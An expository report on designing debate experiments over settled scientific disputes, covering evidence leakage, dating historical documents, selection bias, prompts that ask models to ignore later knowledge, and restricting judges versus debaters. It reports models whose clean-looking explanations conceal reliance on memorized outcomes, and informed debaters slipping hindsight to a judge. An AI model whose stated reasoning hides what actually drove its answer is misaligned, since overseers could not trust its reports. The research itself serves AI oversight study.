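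A search for old papers on what causes ulcers could rank the few that mention bacteria first. Every document would be genuine and correctly dated, but the judge would think the field had taken bacteria much more seriously than it did.

*Bench to the Future*, a forecasting test from the company FutureSearch, has this weakness. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first edition in a paper of the same name. Each question in the third edition comes with tens of thousands of web pages that FutureSearch collected before the answer was known. FutureSearch reports 1,907 questions in its account of the design but 2,386 on its results page.

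*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that the search tool in the second edition ran a live Google search and then dropped every page outside the stored collection. The remaining pages kept the order of Google's current ranking, which the developers acknowledge could leak later information. The same query could also return different results on different days, so nobody could repeat a run exactly.

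*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* instead uses an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the cutoff and the last pre-cutoff version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. A program ranks these documents with BM25, which scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Word rarity can itself leak information from after the cutoff if it is calculated from later documents. For example, "Wuhan" was much rarer in English news before 2020. The archive's word counts therefore come only from documents before the cutoff.

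Word matching misses papers that discuss the same thing in different terms, as the rival sides in a scientific dispute often do. A search for "polywater" would miss papers that use only the term "anomalous water". Gemini scored 0.249 when it could only search the stored evidence with BM25 and 0.227 when it read everything, but Tao and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

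A frozen collection does not guarantee a neutral ranking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, describes a snapshot service that returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoffs. Its search still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search does. Otherwise, the snapshot seems to have kept out later information. A model that used it to forecast 150 settled market questions matched the market's score, but with only a publication-date filter the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score.

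### Having a second model remove the leaks

Experimenters can also keep the live web and have another model check each result before the debater reads it. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) set a date limit on the search and then passed every result to a filter model. The filter received the page's title, address, date and text, along with the cutoff date, but not the question or the answer. Its instructions were to drop any result that mentioned an event after the cutoff, as well as any doubtful result.

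Ma and colleagues then drew 10,000 results that had passed the filter. A stronger model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) for stating facts from after the cutoff, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. The reviewers also checked 1,000 of the results that the model had classified as clean and found no leaks. A sample of that size could still miss a leak rate of about 0.3%, so the true overall rate might be as high as 1.7%.

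That sounds low, but a debate uses many documents. If each result leaks with probability 0.0137, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ results is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0137)^n .$$

The chance of at least one leak is 13% for ten results and 50% for fifty. Two debaters who each run five searches and keep five results from each would read fifty, so about half of the debates would contain a leak. To reduce that to one debate in twenty, only about one in a thousand of the results that pass the filter could be bad. In practice, leaks probably cluster on well-reported questions, so fewer debates would contain one, but those that did would tend to contain several. Even a single leak can be enough to spoil a debate, because the debater it favours has a strong incentive to quote it.

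The filter also removed a lot of legitimate evidence. In a separate comparison of four models, it kept only 40% to 43% of the results. In one case, it mistakenly dropped a page from September 2025 as later than an April 2026 cutoff. Its rules also required it to drop schedules and speculation about later dates. In a scientific dispute, the same rule would remove a paper that predicts what next year's eclipse will show, which may be the best evidence for a theory.

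On a 100-point scale, the four models scored 11 to 19 points higher with filtered search than with no search. They gained another 13 to 16 points when Ma and colleagues removed the filter and kept only the date limit. This second gain comes partly from leaks and partly from legitimate evidence that the filter had deleted. It is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of 27 model configurations in the main test, so readers can't interpret a score without knowing how the experimenter handled the documents.

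Paleka and colleagues note that filters can also delete misleading evidence. If a 2022 article argued for the wrong outcome and its publisher later added a correction, a filter would drop the whole page because of the correction, and the forecaster would never see the argument that might have misled it. Many scientific databases now attach notices to retracted papers. A filter that removes every paper with such a notice would remove evidence for the losing side and make the judge look wiser than it is. Deleting the notice and keeping the paper would be better.

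A filter also doesn't help when the answer is public before the official closing date. One of Ma and colleagues' questions asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix and allowed documents up to June 7. A report of the race came out that day, and one model found it and answered correctly in all three attempts. Scientific disputes have no official closing date, so an experimenter needs to find the first public report of the deciding result and set the cutoff safely before it.

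### Which date counts for an old document

For older disputes, the documents are mostly books, journals and letters, and each may have several dates. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 but revised it heavily in later editions. The phrase "survival of the fittest" first appeared in the fifth edition (1869), and the sixth (1872) added a chapter answering his critics. If a debate set in 1860 used the sixth edition, Darwin's side would have replies to objections that nobody had yet made. Catalogues and modern reprints often show only the year 1859, so the experimenter has to compare the text with a first printing.

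Gregor Mendel read his paper on peas to the Natural History Society in Brünn in February and March 1865, and the society printed it in 1866 in its volume for 1865. A program that dates the paper by its volume would give it to a judge with a cutoff at the end of 1865, when only those who attended the readings had heard it. A printed date can also be later than the actual publication, as with Sigmund Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams*, which came out in November 1899 with the date 1900 on its title page. This kind of error is safer because the experimenter loses a document but doesn't admit one published after the cutoff.

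The date a journal received a paper is also an unreliable guide, because authors revise papers after submitting them, and some add a note in proof about results that arrived just before printing. The printing date is usually the right one to use. If an announcement at a meeting mattered to the dispute, the experimenter can include a newspaper report or the published minutes, each under its own date.

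Later editors and translators also add text. English readers got Mendel's paper in 1901, in a translation with an introduction by William Bateson, his leading supporter in Britain. An introduction like that reveals which side won. A new translation avoids the introduction, but its vocabulary may bring in later ideas. The word "gene", for example, dates from 1909 and would reveal that Mendel's invisible factors later acquired a name.

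Records of old measurements can also change. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 the energy company Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many financial databases no longer give the original figures. A modern table of atomic weights or distances to stars is just as unsuitable for a historical debate. The experimenter should copy the figures from the papers that scientists read at the time.

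A genuine document from the period may have had almost no readers at the time. Darwin's family published a large collection of his letters in 1887. A letter of 1857 in which he admits a difficulty would pass a filter based on when documents were written, although only he and his correspondent had seen it. Mendel's paper went to more than a hundred libraries and societies, yet hardly any biologists noticed it before 1900. Whether the paper belongs in a file for 1870 depends on whom the judge is meant to represent. A botanist who read German and followed local societies might have seen it, but an English geologist would not have.

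### Building an evidence file

The experimenter should begin by writing down the cutoff date and describing an imagined reader, including the languages they read and the libraries they can use. For a debate about polywater with a cutoff of June 1969, this might be a chemist at a British university who can read translations of the main Soviet journals. Writing this description first settles many later choices before anyone can see which side of the debate those choices help.

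The experimenter can find documents by starting with the latest surveys and each side's main papers from before the cutoff, then following their references backwards. A paper can cite only what already existed or what its author knew was about to appear, so this search will almost never find a document from after the cutoff. Searching forwards, through lists of later papers that cite an old one, lets the judgment of people who knew the outcome affect the selection. Following references will also miss some relevant papers, because rivals sometimes ignore each other. Reading one or two years of the main journals would catch some of these.

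The experimenter next gets images of the original pages and transcribes them. Software that uses a modern AI model to read scans can insert modern facts, as Levine and colleagues found, so a person should check the transcription against the page. The experimenter then removes any covers, library descriptions, introductions and notes added later. With fifty documents, two people can read everything, which is impossible with a snapshot of 20 million pages. A filter model like Ma and colleagues' can mark suspicious passages, but a person should decide what to remove.

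Each document also needs a record of these decisions. The table shows a possible record for Mendel's paper, in a file on whether inherited traits blend or pass on intact, with a cutoff at the end of 1870.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Text | German text of the first printing, with a new translation |
| First heard | Natural History Society in Brünn, February and March 1865 |
| First printed | 1866, in the society's volume for 1865 |
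| Possible readers | The society's members and the libraries that received its journal |
| Removed | Later introductions and notes, and the phrase "Mendel's laws" |
| Reason to include | The botanist Hermann Hoffmann cited it in 1869 |

Finally, the experimenter freezes the evidence file before any debate. Mao stores research questions in append-only files, and an automatic check requires a new version for any edit to a published question. The same rule suits an evidence file. Without it, an experimenter who sees the judge reject a correct theory may be tempted to add the paper that would have persuaded the judge.

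The judge should also have the same documents when it decides without a debate. If it reads them only in the debate condition, the measured gain from debate will include whatever the judge could have learned by reading alone.

If everyone reads the same fixed file in full, they need no search engine, so no modern ranking can affect what they see. But this works only if the file is short enough for every participant to read. A present-day model can take in dozens of papers, while talkie has room for only a few paragraphs from each side. Somebody would have to choose those paragraphs, and that choice would largely determine what the debate is about.

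### How the selection can favour the side that later won

A person who chooses fifty documents out of thousands is selecting evidence, as a search engine does when it ranks pages, and usually knows how the dispute ended. The record for Mendel's paper includes a reason from the period for choosing it, Hoffmann's citation, but that citation is obscure, and hardly anyone would look for it without already knowing that Mendel was right. Mendel's paper would also make up a twentieth of the evidence in a file of twenty documents, though it was a tiny fraction of the botanical literature of the 1860s.

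Even a mild preference can change the balance. Suppose that 20% of the relevant papers from before the cutoff support the theory that later won, and that the experimenter is three times as likely to pick one of these as any other. Their expected share of a large file is then

$$\frac{3 \times 0.2}{3 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 43\% .$$

A judge that knows nothing of the outcome would think the experts were almost evenly divided, although four papers in five opposed the theory. It might then reach the right verdict because of the selection, with or without a debate. The selective keeping and scanning that Evans described adds to this effect before the experimenter starts.

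One correction is to give each side the same number of pages, which provides both debaters with material but also makes a fringe theory look like half of the field. To offset this, an experimenter could state how many experts held each view at the time, using a survey from the period. Another option is to choose documents by a rule that needs no judgment, such as taking the papers that other scientists cited most often before the cutoff. That rule would leave out Mendel, and a judge that then rejected his theory would be acting much as botanists did in 1870.

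Leaving out a decisive document can do as much harm as including one from after the cutoff date. Tao and colleagues had a model examine the cases in which forecasters did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information that the search had missed as to information that the forecaster had misread. The model knew the outcomes, which may have made it too easy to identify a missing fact, but the result suggests that experimenters should not try to keep out late documents simply by including fewer documents.

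An experimenter can test a file for this bias, for example by adapting the comparison of matched papers in *OWE-Bench*. Each pair would contain two papers from the same year and field with equal citation counts at the cutoff, only one of which later became famous. If the file contains the famous paper much more often than the other, the outcome has influenced the selection.

Another test is to have two people separately build files for the same dispute, with the same cutoff date and imagined reader, and give both files to the same judge. Tao and colleagues ran a comparable test by giving Gemini evidence from each of the four search services. Its Brier score varied by up to 0.043, while four models reading the same evidence differed by at most 0.027. If a judge gives a theory 30% after reading one file and 60% after reading the other, a debate gain of ten points could easily be due to the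 choice of documents. Historians who estimate the justified verdict should also work from the file the judge read, since they would otherwise draw on their wider knowledge of the period and set a standard that no judge could meet.

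## Telling a present-day model to reason as if it were the past

A present-day model given only papers printed before 1931 has still learned from its training data that continents move. The simplest remedy is to tell it to disregard everything it learned about later years, but the evidence suggests that this does more to stop a model from mentioning the outcome of a dispute than from using it. The instruction takes a paragraph of text, and experimenters can try it on any model, including the strongest ones, whose developers keep the weights private. If it stopped models from using the outcome, nobody would need to train period models or wait for new disputes to end.

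### The instructions in use

Many instructions give the model a date at which its memory ends. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose December 31 of a given year and told models to assume they had never learned anything after that date, even if it now seemed obvious. In a second version of the prompt, they also forbade the models to refer to or reason about any later event or trend.

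Other instructions give the model a date or a persona and leave the limit implicit. An experimenter might tell the model that today is May 1, 2009. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write like people of the past, gives the example of asking for an answer in the manner of an American fashion writer in the 1870s. For a debate, an experimenter might combine a persona and date with an explicit limit, telling the judge that it is a geologist in December 1930 who knows nothing that geologists learned later.

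The wording of the instruction affects how well a model keeps to a past date. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, compared "Assume today is May 1, 2009" with an instruction to use only information from before that date. Models revealed later facts less often with the second instruction, which states the same limit outright. They also did better when the instruction came before the question rather than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that models respond to the phrasing and do not check each fact against the date. Giving the model only a persona from the past is therefore probably the weakest choice. Their tests used single questions and short articles, whereas a debate puts pages of speeches between the instruction and the verdict.

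Recent models still reveal later facts under these instructions. The table shows how often three of them gave the real outcome of an event when they were told to use a cutoff shortly before it. The last column shows the share of claims in encyclopedia-style articles that were facts from after the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Later facts in articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
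| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 15.8% |

### Not mentioning the outcome and not being influenced by it

A juror can obey an order not to discuss an inadmissible confession and still vote to convict because of it. In the same way, a model can leave later facts out of its answer while those facts determine what the answer is. For a debate on a settled dispute, the judge's verdict $v$ on a case $x$ should satisfy

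$$P_{\text{told to forget}}(v \mid x) = P_{\text{never saw}}(v \mid x),$$

where the left side is the probability that the instructed model reaches the verdict, and the right side is the probability for an otherwise identical model that never saw the outcome. Reading the judge's explanation cannot establish this. An explanation without a single late fact is compatible with any difference between the two sides.

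Ding and colleagues measured only what the models stated. For an event that happened after the cutoff, they counted a leak whenever the answer $\hat{y}$ matched the true outcome $a^*$:

$$L = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = a^*].$$

This measure can overcount or undercount leaks. On the day before an election, a well-informed person can often name the winner, so some of the matches in the table's first column may be predictions rather than leaks. Ding and colleagues attribute the higher rate one day before an event to the models' poor sense of exact dates, but events also become easier to predict as they approach. If a judge moves from 30% to 65% because it has memorized the outcome, but never mentions that outcome, the measure would not count this as a leak.

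### Whether the instruction changes the answer

Gao and colleagues wrote three sets of questions to find out what kinds of knowledge an instruction can suppress. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. The table gives an example from each set and the average success rate.

| What the model should disregard | Questions | Example | Instructed cutoff | Expected answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
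| A later fact | 675 | Who is the US president? | 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | An imitation of a ticking clock | 70.0% |
| A later event that affected the answer | 689 | In what year were the Tokyo Olympics held? | 2018 | 2020 | 19.2% |

In 2018, the organisers had scheduled the Tokyo Olympics for 2020, but the pandemic later delayed them until 2021. A model that knew nothing after 2018 would say 2020. When told to reason as if it were the past, however, the models mostly gave the same answers to questions of this kind as they would have without the instruction. Gao and colleagues conclude that such an instruction works fairly well when a question asks directly for the fact the model should ignore, and badly when that fact only affects the answer. The Olympics question never mentions the pandemic, so the model has no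 cue to disregard it.

A debate about a scientific dispute is closer to the Olympics question. In a debate about polywater, the judge must decide whether a strange liquid is a new form of water, not recall what Denis Rousseau published about it in 1971. The judge's knowledge of Rousseau's result can still determine the answer, even if the answer never mentions it.

The 2025 paper *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables and often got the exact figures. Telling the model to respect a historical limit did not prevent this, and neither did hiding identifying details.

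The high success rates on facts and word meanings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction changed the model's answer. The factual questions had only two options, and every question was about something that had changed. A model could therefore succeed by using its knowledge of the outcome to pick the other option.

In one example from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, telling it to use only knowledge up to the end of 2020. Reasoning step by step, the model wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on June 9, 2021. It then wrote that its knowledge ended in 2020 and answered "no", which counts as a success.

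A judge in a historical debate could do the same thing less openly. Told to reason as of 1930, it might recall that geologists later accepted continental drift, infer that the expected answer is "no", and reject the theory. In the formula for partial recall given earlier, $p' = (1-w)p + wy$, this corresponds to a negative $w$. If the probability based on the 1930 evidence is 30%, the theory is true and $w$ is $-0.2$, the judge reports 16%. Its memory makes it look worse than a judge that has no memory of the outcome, and a good debate might look useless because the judge gives the period's answer regardless of the arguments.

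The measure for word meanings is looser still. Gao and colleagues converted each definition $o$ into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how close it was to the old and new senses of the word:

$$s(o) = \frac{\cos(o, y_{\text{old}})}{\cos(o, y_{\text{old}}) + \cos(o, y_{\text{new}})} .$$

Here $\cos$ is higher when two meanings are more alike. A pair of definitions counts as a success if $s$ is larger for the one written with the instruction than for the one written without it, however small the difference. If the instruction had no effect and the wording varied at random, about half of the pairs would count as successes. A rate of 70% is better than chance, but it doesn't mean the models gave the old meaning 70% of the time.

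### Whether the forecasts are as poor as they should be

Li and colleagues avoided these problems by measuring the accuracy of probabilities. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Of these questions, 201 had been settled before any model's knowledge cutoff, so the models had probably seen the outcomes and had to simulate ignorance. The other 276 were settled after every model's cutoff, so the models were truly ignorant. With $B$ as the Brier score, the gap is

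$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[B] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[B].$$

If the instruction made the models ignorant of the outcomes and the two sets of questions were equally hard, $\Delta$ would be about zero. A positive $\Delta$ means the models did better on the questions whose outcomes they were supposed to disregard.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where the remaining difference was 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for models to disregard. If so, major scientific reversals should be among the hardest outcomes to suppress.

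The same gap could appear if the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in each question's first two weeks. People scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, which suggests the two sets were almost equally hard for them. But those people forecast from the date each question opened, while the models had to reason from January 2023. A model that followed this instruction would be forecasting only about a year ahead for the earlier questions, but two years or more for the later ones. Some of the remaining 52% may therefore be due to the longer horizon rather than leakage.

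Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this weakness. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended around the turn of 2025 and GPT-5.1's in September 2024, so questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. On these questions DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. These scores are roughly equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 63% and 55%, respectively. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21, so greater skill does not explain its lead on the late-2024 questions.

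This comparison covers only one pair of models. Li and colleagues also give two dates for DeepSeek's cutoff, December 2024 and January 2025. If December is right, DeepSeek may not have seen some of the outcomes, and the comparison would understate the leak.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much memory still influences an instructed model. Under Zhang and Stadie's rule, recall multiplies the honest Brier score by $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the strength of that influence. If DeepSeek's honest score on these questions was between 0.204 and 0.23, then $w$ was about 0.2. A judge influenced that much would show only about three-fifths to two-thirds of the true debate gain. This value of $w$ is probably an average over many questions on which the model recalled nothing and a few, such as those about famous disputes, on which it recalled a great deal.

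Comparing two conditions that share leakage cancels it out only if it shifts both by the same amount. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) relies on this in an experiment on why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021. It gives one model several personas and assumes that knowledge of the outcome shifts all their forecasts equally, so that the differences between them remain valid. But under Zhang and Stadie's rule, memory pulls each forecast part of the way towards the outcome, so the differences between personas shrink, just as the debate gain does. If recall is stronger for one persona than for another, the result can be wrong in either direction.

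### Clean explanations that still carry the outcome

Li and colleagues also asked the models to explain their reasoning before giving a probability. GPT-4o then checked each explanation for references to anything after the instructed cutoff. With the instruction, over 98% of the explanations made no such references, yet the gap remained. Two explanations for questions from 2023 show how much leaks can differ.

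Gemini 2.5 Flash had to estimate whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It said that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, and gave a probability of 100%. This leak is obvious because both votes came after the instructed cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare within a year, started from 10% to 20%, and answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. The explanation is sensible and contains no fact from after the cutoff, and a careful person might also have lowered the estimate to 4%, so nobody can tell from the text whether the model's memory of later events helped.

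The automatic check looked for forbidden facts, and it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 36 explanations. But knowing the outcome can also influence which considerations a model raises and how much weight it gives them, and the check did not look for that. In a debate, a judge that explains its verdict entirely from the evidence file may still have chosen that verdict because it knew the outcome.

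### Why reasoning models look better in one study and worse in the other

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better at disregarding events that affect an answer indirectly. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Yet Li and colleagues found that reasoning models leaked more. With the cutoff instruction, the reasoning models' average gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models, and it grew to 0.097 when they had to explain their reasoning.

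The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues asked questions for which the period's answer is clear. A reasoning model can remember that the Olympics took place in 2021, notice that a pandemic it should not know about caused the delay, and work out that someone in 2018 would have said 2020. The model role-plays well, but it does so by using its knowledge of the outcome to decide what to leave out.

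The forecasting questions in the other study have no such answer to work out. Nobody knows exactly what probability a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given to a ceasefire, so a remembered outcome can shift the model's estimate without contradicting its reasoning. A judge's verdict on an open scientific dispute is also a matter of degree, so the forecasting result is the better guide to how a reasoning model would judge. The other result suggests that the model could at least keep sounding like a debater from the period.

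The size of the difference between the groups is doubtful. Li and colleagues had only three models in the reasoning group, all large, and large models tend to remember more. A larger gap might come from better memory rather than from training in reasoning. They also counted OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models as ordinary, although OpenAI trained those to reason as well.

### Having the model restate the limit

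Asai and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction by having the model write a sentence or two before its answer. The model first states its limit, for example that its knowledge ends on December 31, 2004. It then gives a short overview of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The idea is that a model is more likely to keep to a limit it has just stated, and that recalling dated facts directs it to the right period.

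They tested this on Gao and colleagues' questions with the original instruction. For the questions about indirect effects, they also used a stricter measure, under which the model must choose the answer that fits the cutoff, not just a different one. The table shows the results on that measure.

| Model | Instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
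| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success. Asai and colleagues suspect that a longer explanation leads the model to recall relevant events from after the cutoff and then return to the modern answer. A debate also makes a model produce and read long arguments, so it may prompt the same recall.

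Even the stricter measure depends heavily on the choice of questions. On the looser measure, which counts any changed answer, GPT-4o succeeded 56.7% of the time with the original instruction, although Gao and colleagues had reported 14.4% for the same model and instruction. Asai and colleagues used only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference. The gains within their experiment are more trustworthy than the percentages.

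To see whether the distance between cutoff and event matters, they also asked Llama whether 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards had ever occurred. They set the cutoff zero to nine years before each event, so the expected answer was always "no". The original instruction succeeded in 67.3% of cases when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and 74.9% when it fell nine years earlier. Adding both recall steps raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%.

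That pattern is a problem for debate because the plain instruction did worst just before disputes ended, when a judge has the most evidence to work with.

Some failures occurred with every version of the prompt. A model asked to define "flash mob" using only knowledge from before 2003 gave the modern definition each time. When the prompt told it to recall relevant facts first, it wrote that the term had become popular after an event in 2003, and then defined it anyway.

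Some of the successes are odd too. One question asks when YouTube launched its programme for paying video makers, with a cutoff before YouTube existed. The model, with the recall steps, chose the expected answer, "never launched", whereas a person in 2004 would have asked what YouTube was. Asai and colleagues caution that their method cannot guarantee true forgetting. The method is easy to add to a debater's instructions, where it should reduce accidental mentions of the outcome, but it gives no good reason to trust a judge.

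### Sounding like the past

A model told to write as if it were in the past can also get the style wrong. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, mostly dated the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period's style closely, though its continuations made less sense.

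Further training on period text improved the style of a present-day model. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on about 200 period passages for $29.50 and asked experts to pick out the genuine passage from four candidates. The experts chose the real one 56% of the time, the retrained model's version 30% and GPT-4o's 10%. Without this training, up to 20% of models' answers included remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by something the writer should not have known. A debater who made such a remark would reveal the outcome to the judge.

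Newer models are far better at writing as if it were the past. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues asked models 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The writing of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, usually appeared to date from within four years of the requested year. On tasks such as writing a passage that a given author might have written, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, while GPT-4o scored 26.0. Genuine period text averages 90. The description of the author also matters. GPT-5.4's score on these tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it received descriptions from other questions.

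The models still tend to exaggerate the differences between the past and the present, writing dialogue with too many "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious. Similarly, a model playing a geologist of 1930 might be more dogmatic about fixed continents than most real geologists were, and its verdict would then reflect a modern idea of how stubborn people used to be.

Better role-play may not make a better judge either. Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on what they know rather than from models kept ignorant of later events. This is plausible for portraying the past, since historians describe old opinions well while knowing how things turned out. But a perfect imitation of a typical geologist of 1930 would give the typical verdict of 1930 whatever the debaters said. The test needs a judge that follows the arguments from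 the evidence of the time, even where most people then did not.

An older test, *TimeChara* (2024), examined a related problem with fictional characters fixed at one point in their story. Some of its questions are about events in the character's future, and others are about past events at which the character was or was not present. The questions about past events also matter for historical debates, because a model may have read private letters, such as Darwin's, that became public only later.

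### Changing the model's training

Ding and colleagues tried to teach models to recognise facts from after a cutoff date. GPT-5.4 read a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, then explained whether the answer used any later information. They trained two small Qwen models to write the same critiques. Afterwards, the smaller model gave the true outcome of later events in 0.75% of its answers, down from 76.75%, and the larger one in 5.8%, down from 69.8%. These reductions are much larger than any prompt achieved. But a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome sometimes guesses it correctly, so a rate near zero could mean that the model declines to answer or avoids an outcome it knows. This measure can't be used to distinguish either behaviour from ignorance. The models also still included later facts in 12% to 14% of the claims in their articles.

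Evans proposed training one model on text from all periods, with a clear date on every document, so that it could then be asked to write as of a chosen date. The model would have far more text to learn from than a period model, so it could probably reason much better. Asai and colleagues describe earlier work by Dhingra and colleagues (2022), in which models trained on dated text learned to treat facts as true at particular times. Gao and colleagues suspect that missing dates in ordinary training text are one reason why instructions fail. Models already learn an implicit current year from their training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated this year for 13 models from the tense they used for different years, and the estimates were within a year of the training cutoff on average. A date label might let an experimenter change that year. But the same weights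 would store the geology of both 1930 and 1970, and nothing would prevent one from influencing the other. Evans acknowledged that such a model could be contaminated and saw it as a supplement to true period models.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. *ExAnte* (2025) considers this impractical when every question has its own cutoff, although an experimenter with one dispute and one date would need to do it only once. Merchant (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, trains one small model on text to forget, such as everything after 2010, and another on text to keep, then uses the pair to correct a large model. Merchant reports that this removes both exact wording and general knowledge. But the large model's weights do not change, so they still contain the knowledge, and the correction only keeps it out of the output. When a method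 does alter the weights, a little further training on related text can bring back facts the model had stopped giving. For this use, it is important to know whether a long debate full of period names and experiments could do the same without any training. Li and colleagues leave open whether unlearning would close the gap they measured. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) looks inside a model for patterns of activity that accompany hindsight, as opposed to reasoning from what people expected at the time. If such patterns prove reliable, experimenters could try to weaken them while the judge reads the debate.

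## Which participants must be restricted, and what the debate itself lets through

A debate has two debaters and a judge, and an experimenter can restrict some of them without restricting the others. A participant is restricted if neither its training data nor its documents contain anything from after the cutoff date, and informed if it knows how the dispute ended. A model that knows the outcome but is told to disregard it still counts as informed.

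Debaters who know how a dispute ended can reveal the outcome to the judge in speeches that cite nothing later than the cutoff date. Restricting only the judge may therefore not be enough, even though the experimenter scores only the judge's verdict. Restricting the debaters too is difficult because models trained only on text from before the cutoff are weak, and few disputes have ended since the strongest models finished training.

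### What each arrangement would measure

When both debaters and the judge are restricted, the experiment tests whether argument over the period's evidence leads the judge towards the truth. None of them knows the answer, as with the open conceptual questions that researchers most want to debate. The debaters can still know more than the judge if the experimenter gives them the whole evidence file and shows the judge only a few extracts.

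Restricting only the judge resembles the oversight of a more capable system. A judge with an 1870 cutoff that hears two present-day models debate inheritance is in much the same position as a person today whose AI advisers know far more biology. The rules of evidence determine what this setup tests. If the debaters may describe later discoveries, the judge has to decide whether to believe reports it cannot check, which is a reasonable test of oversight but hardly depends on the evidence of 1870. If the debaters may cite only documents from before the cutoff, their knowledge of the outcome still affects which documents they choose and what they say about them.

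Debate between two present-day models is also an imperfect stand-in for oversight, because both have learned the same answer from the same textbooks and the one defending a false answer can recognize that it is false. When a more capable system faces an open question, it may not have the answer, and both debaters may be wrong without recognizing it.

An unrestricted judge can ignore restricted debaters and answer from memory, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether the debate helped. The speeches are still useful, because the experimenter can save them for a restricted judge or ask a historian which evidence from the period the debaters missed. If neither the debaters nor the judge are restricted, the experiment is mostly practice for the restricted version, although it would be a bad sign if the debaters talked the judge out of right answers.

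| Who is restricted | What the result can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters and judge | Whether argument over the period's evidence leads to the truth | Strong restricted models exist only for recent disputes |
| Judge only | Whether an ignorant judge can learn the truth from debaters who know it | The debaters may reveal the outcome instead of arguing for it |
| Debaters only | How good the arguments are that ignorant debaters find | The judge does not need the arguments |
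| Nobody | Whether the procedure runs, and whether debate misleads a judge who knows the answer | Memory determines most verdicts |

Comparing the first two arrangements would measure how much the speeches leak. Let $A_0$ be a restricted judge's accuracy without a debate, $A_R$ its accuracy after restricted debaters have argued, and $A_I$ its accuracy after informed ones have. Then

$$A_I - A_0 = (A_R - A_0) + (A_I - A_R).$$

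The first bracket is the gain from arguing over the evidence, and the second is the further gain from the debaters knowing the outcome. If the three accuracies were 55%, 63% and 75%, informed debaters would appear to add 20 points, but only 8 of those would come from arguments that debaters ignorant of the outcome could have made.

The comparison is fair only if both pairs of debaters are equally skilled, but a present-day model argues far better than talkie. One solution, which nobody seems to have tried, is to use the same strong model for both pairs, with training that ended before scientists settled the dispute, and privately tell only one pair which side won. Any difference in the judge's accuracy then comes from that information.

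### How an informed debater gives away the outcome

A debater can introduce an idea from after the cutoff using only words that were available before it. In a debate about Mendel with a cutoff of 1870, a debater who knows later science might suggest that his invisible factors sit on the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus. Every word would be acceptable in 1870, but biologists worked out this connection only after 1900.

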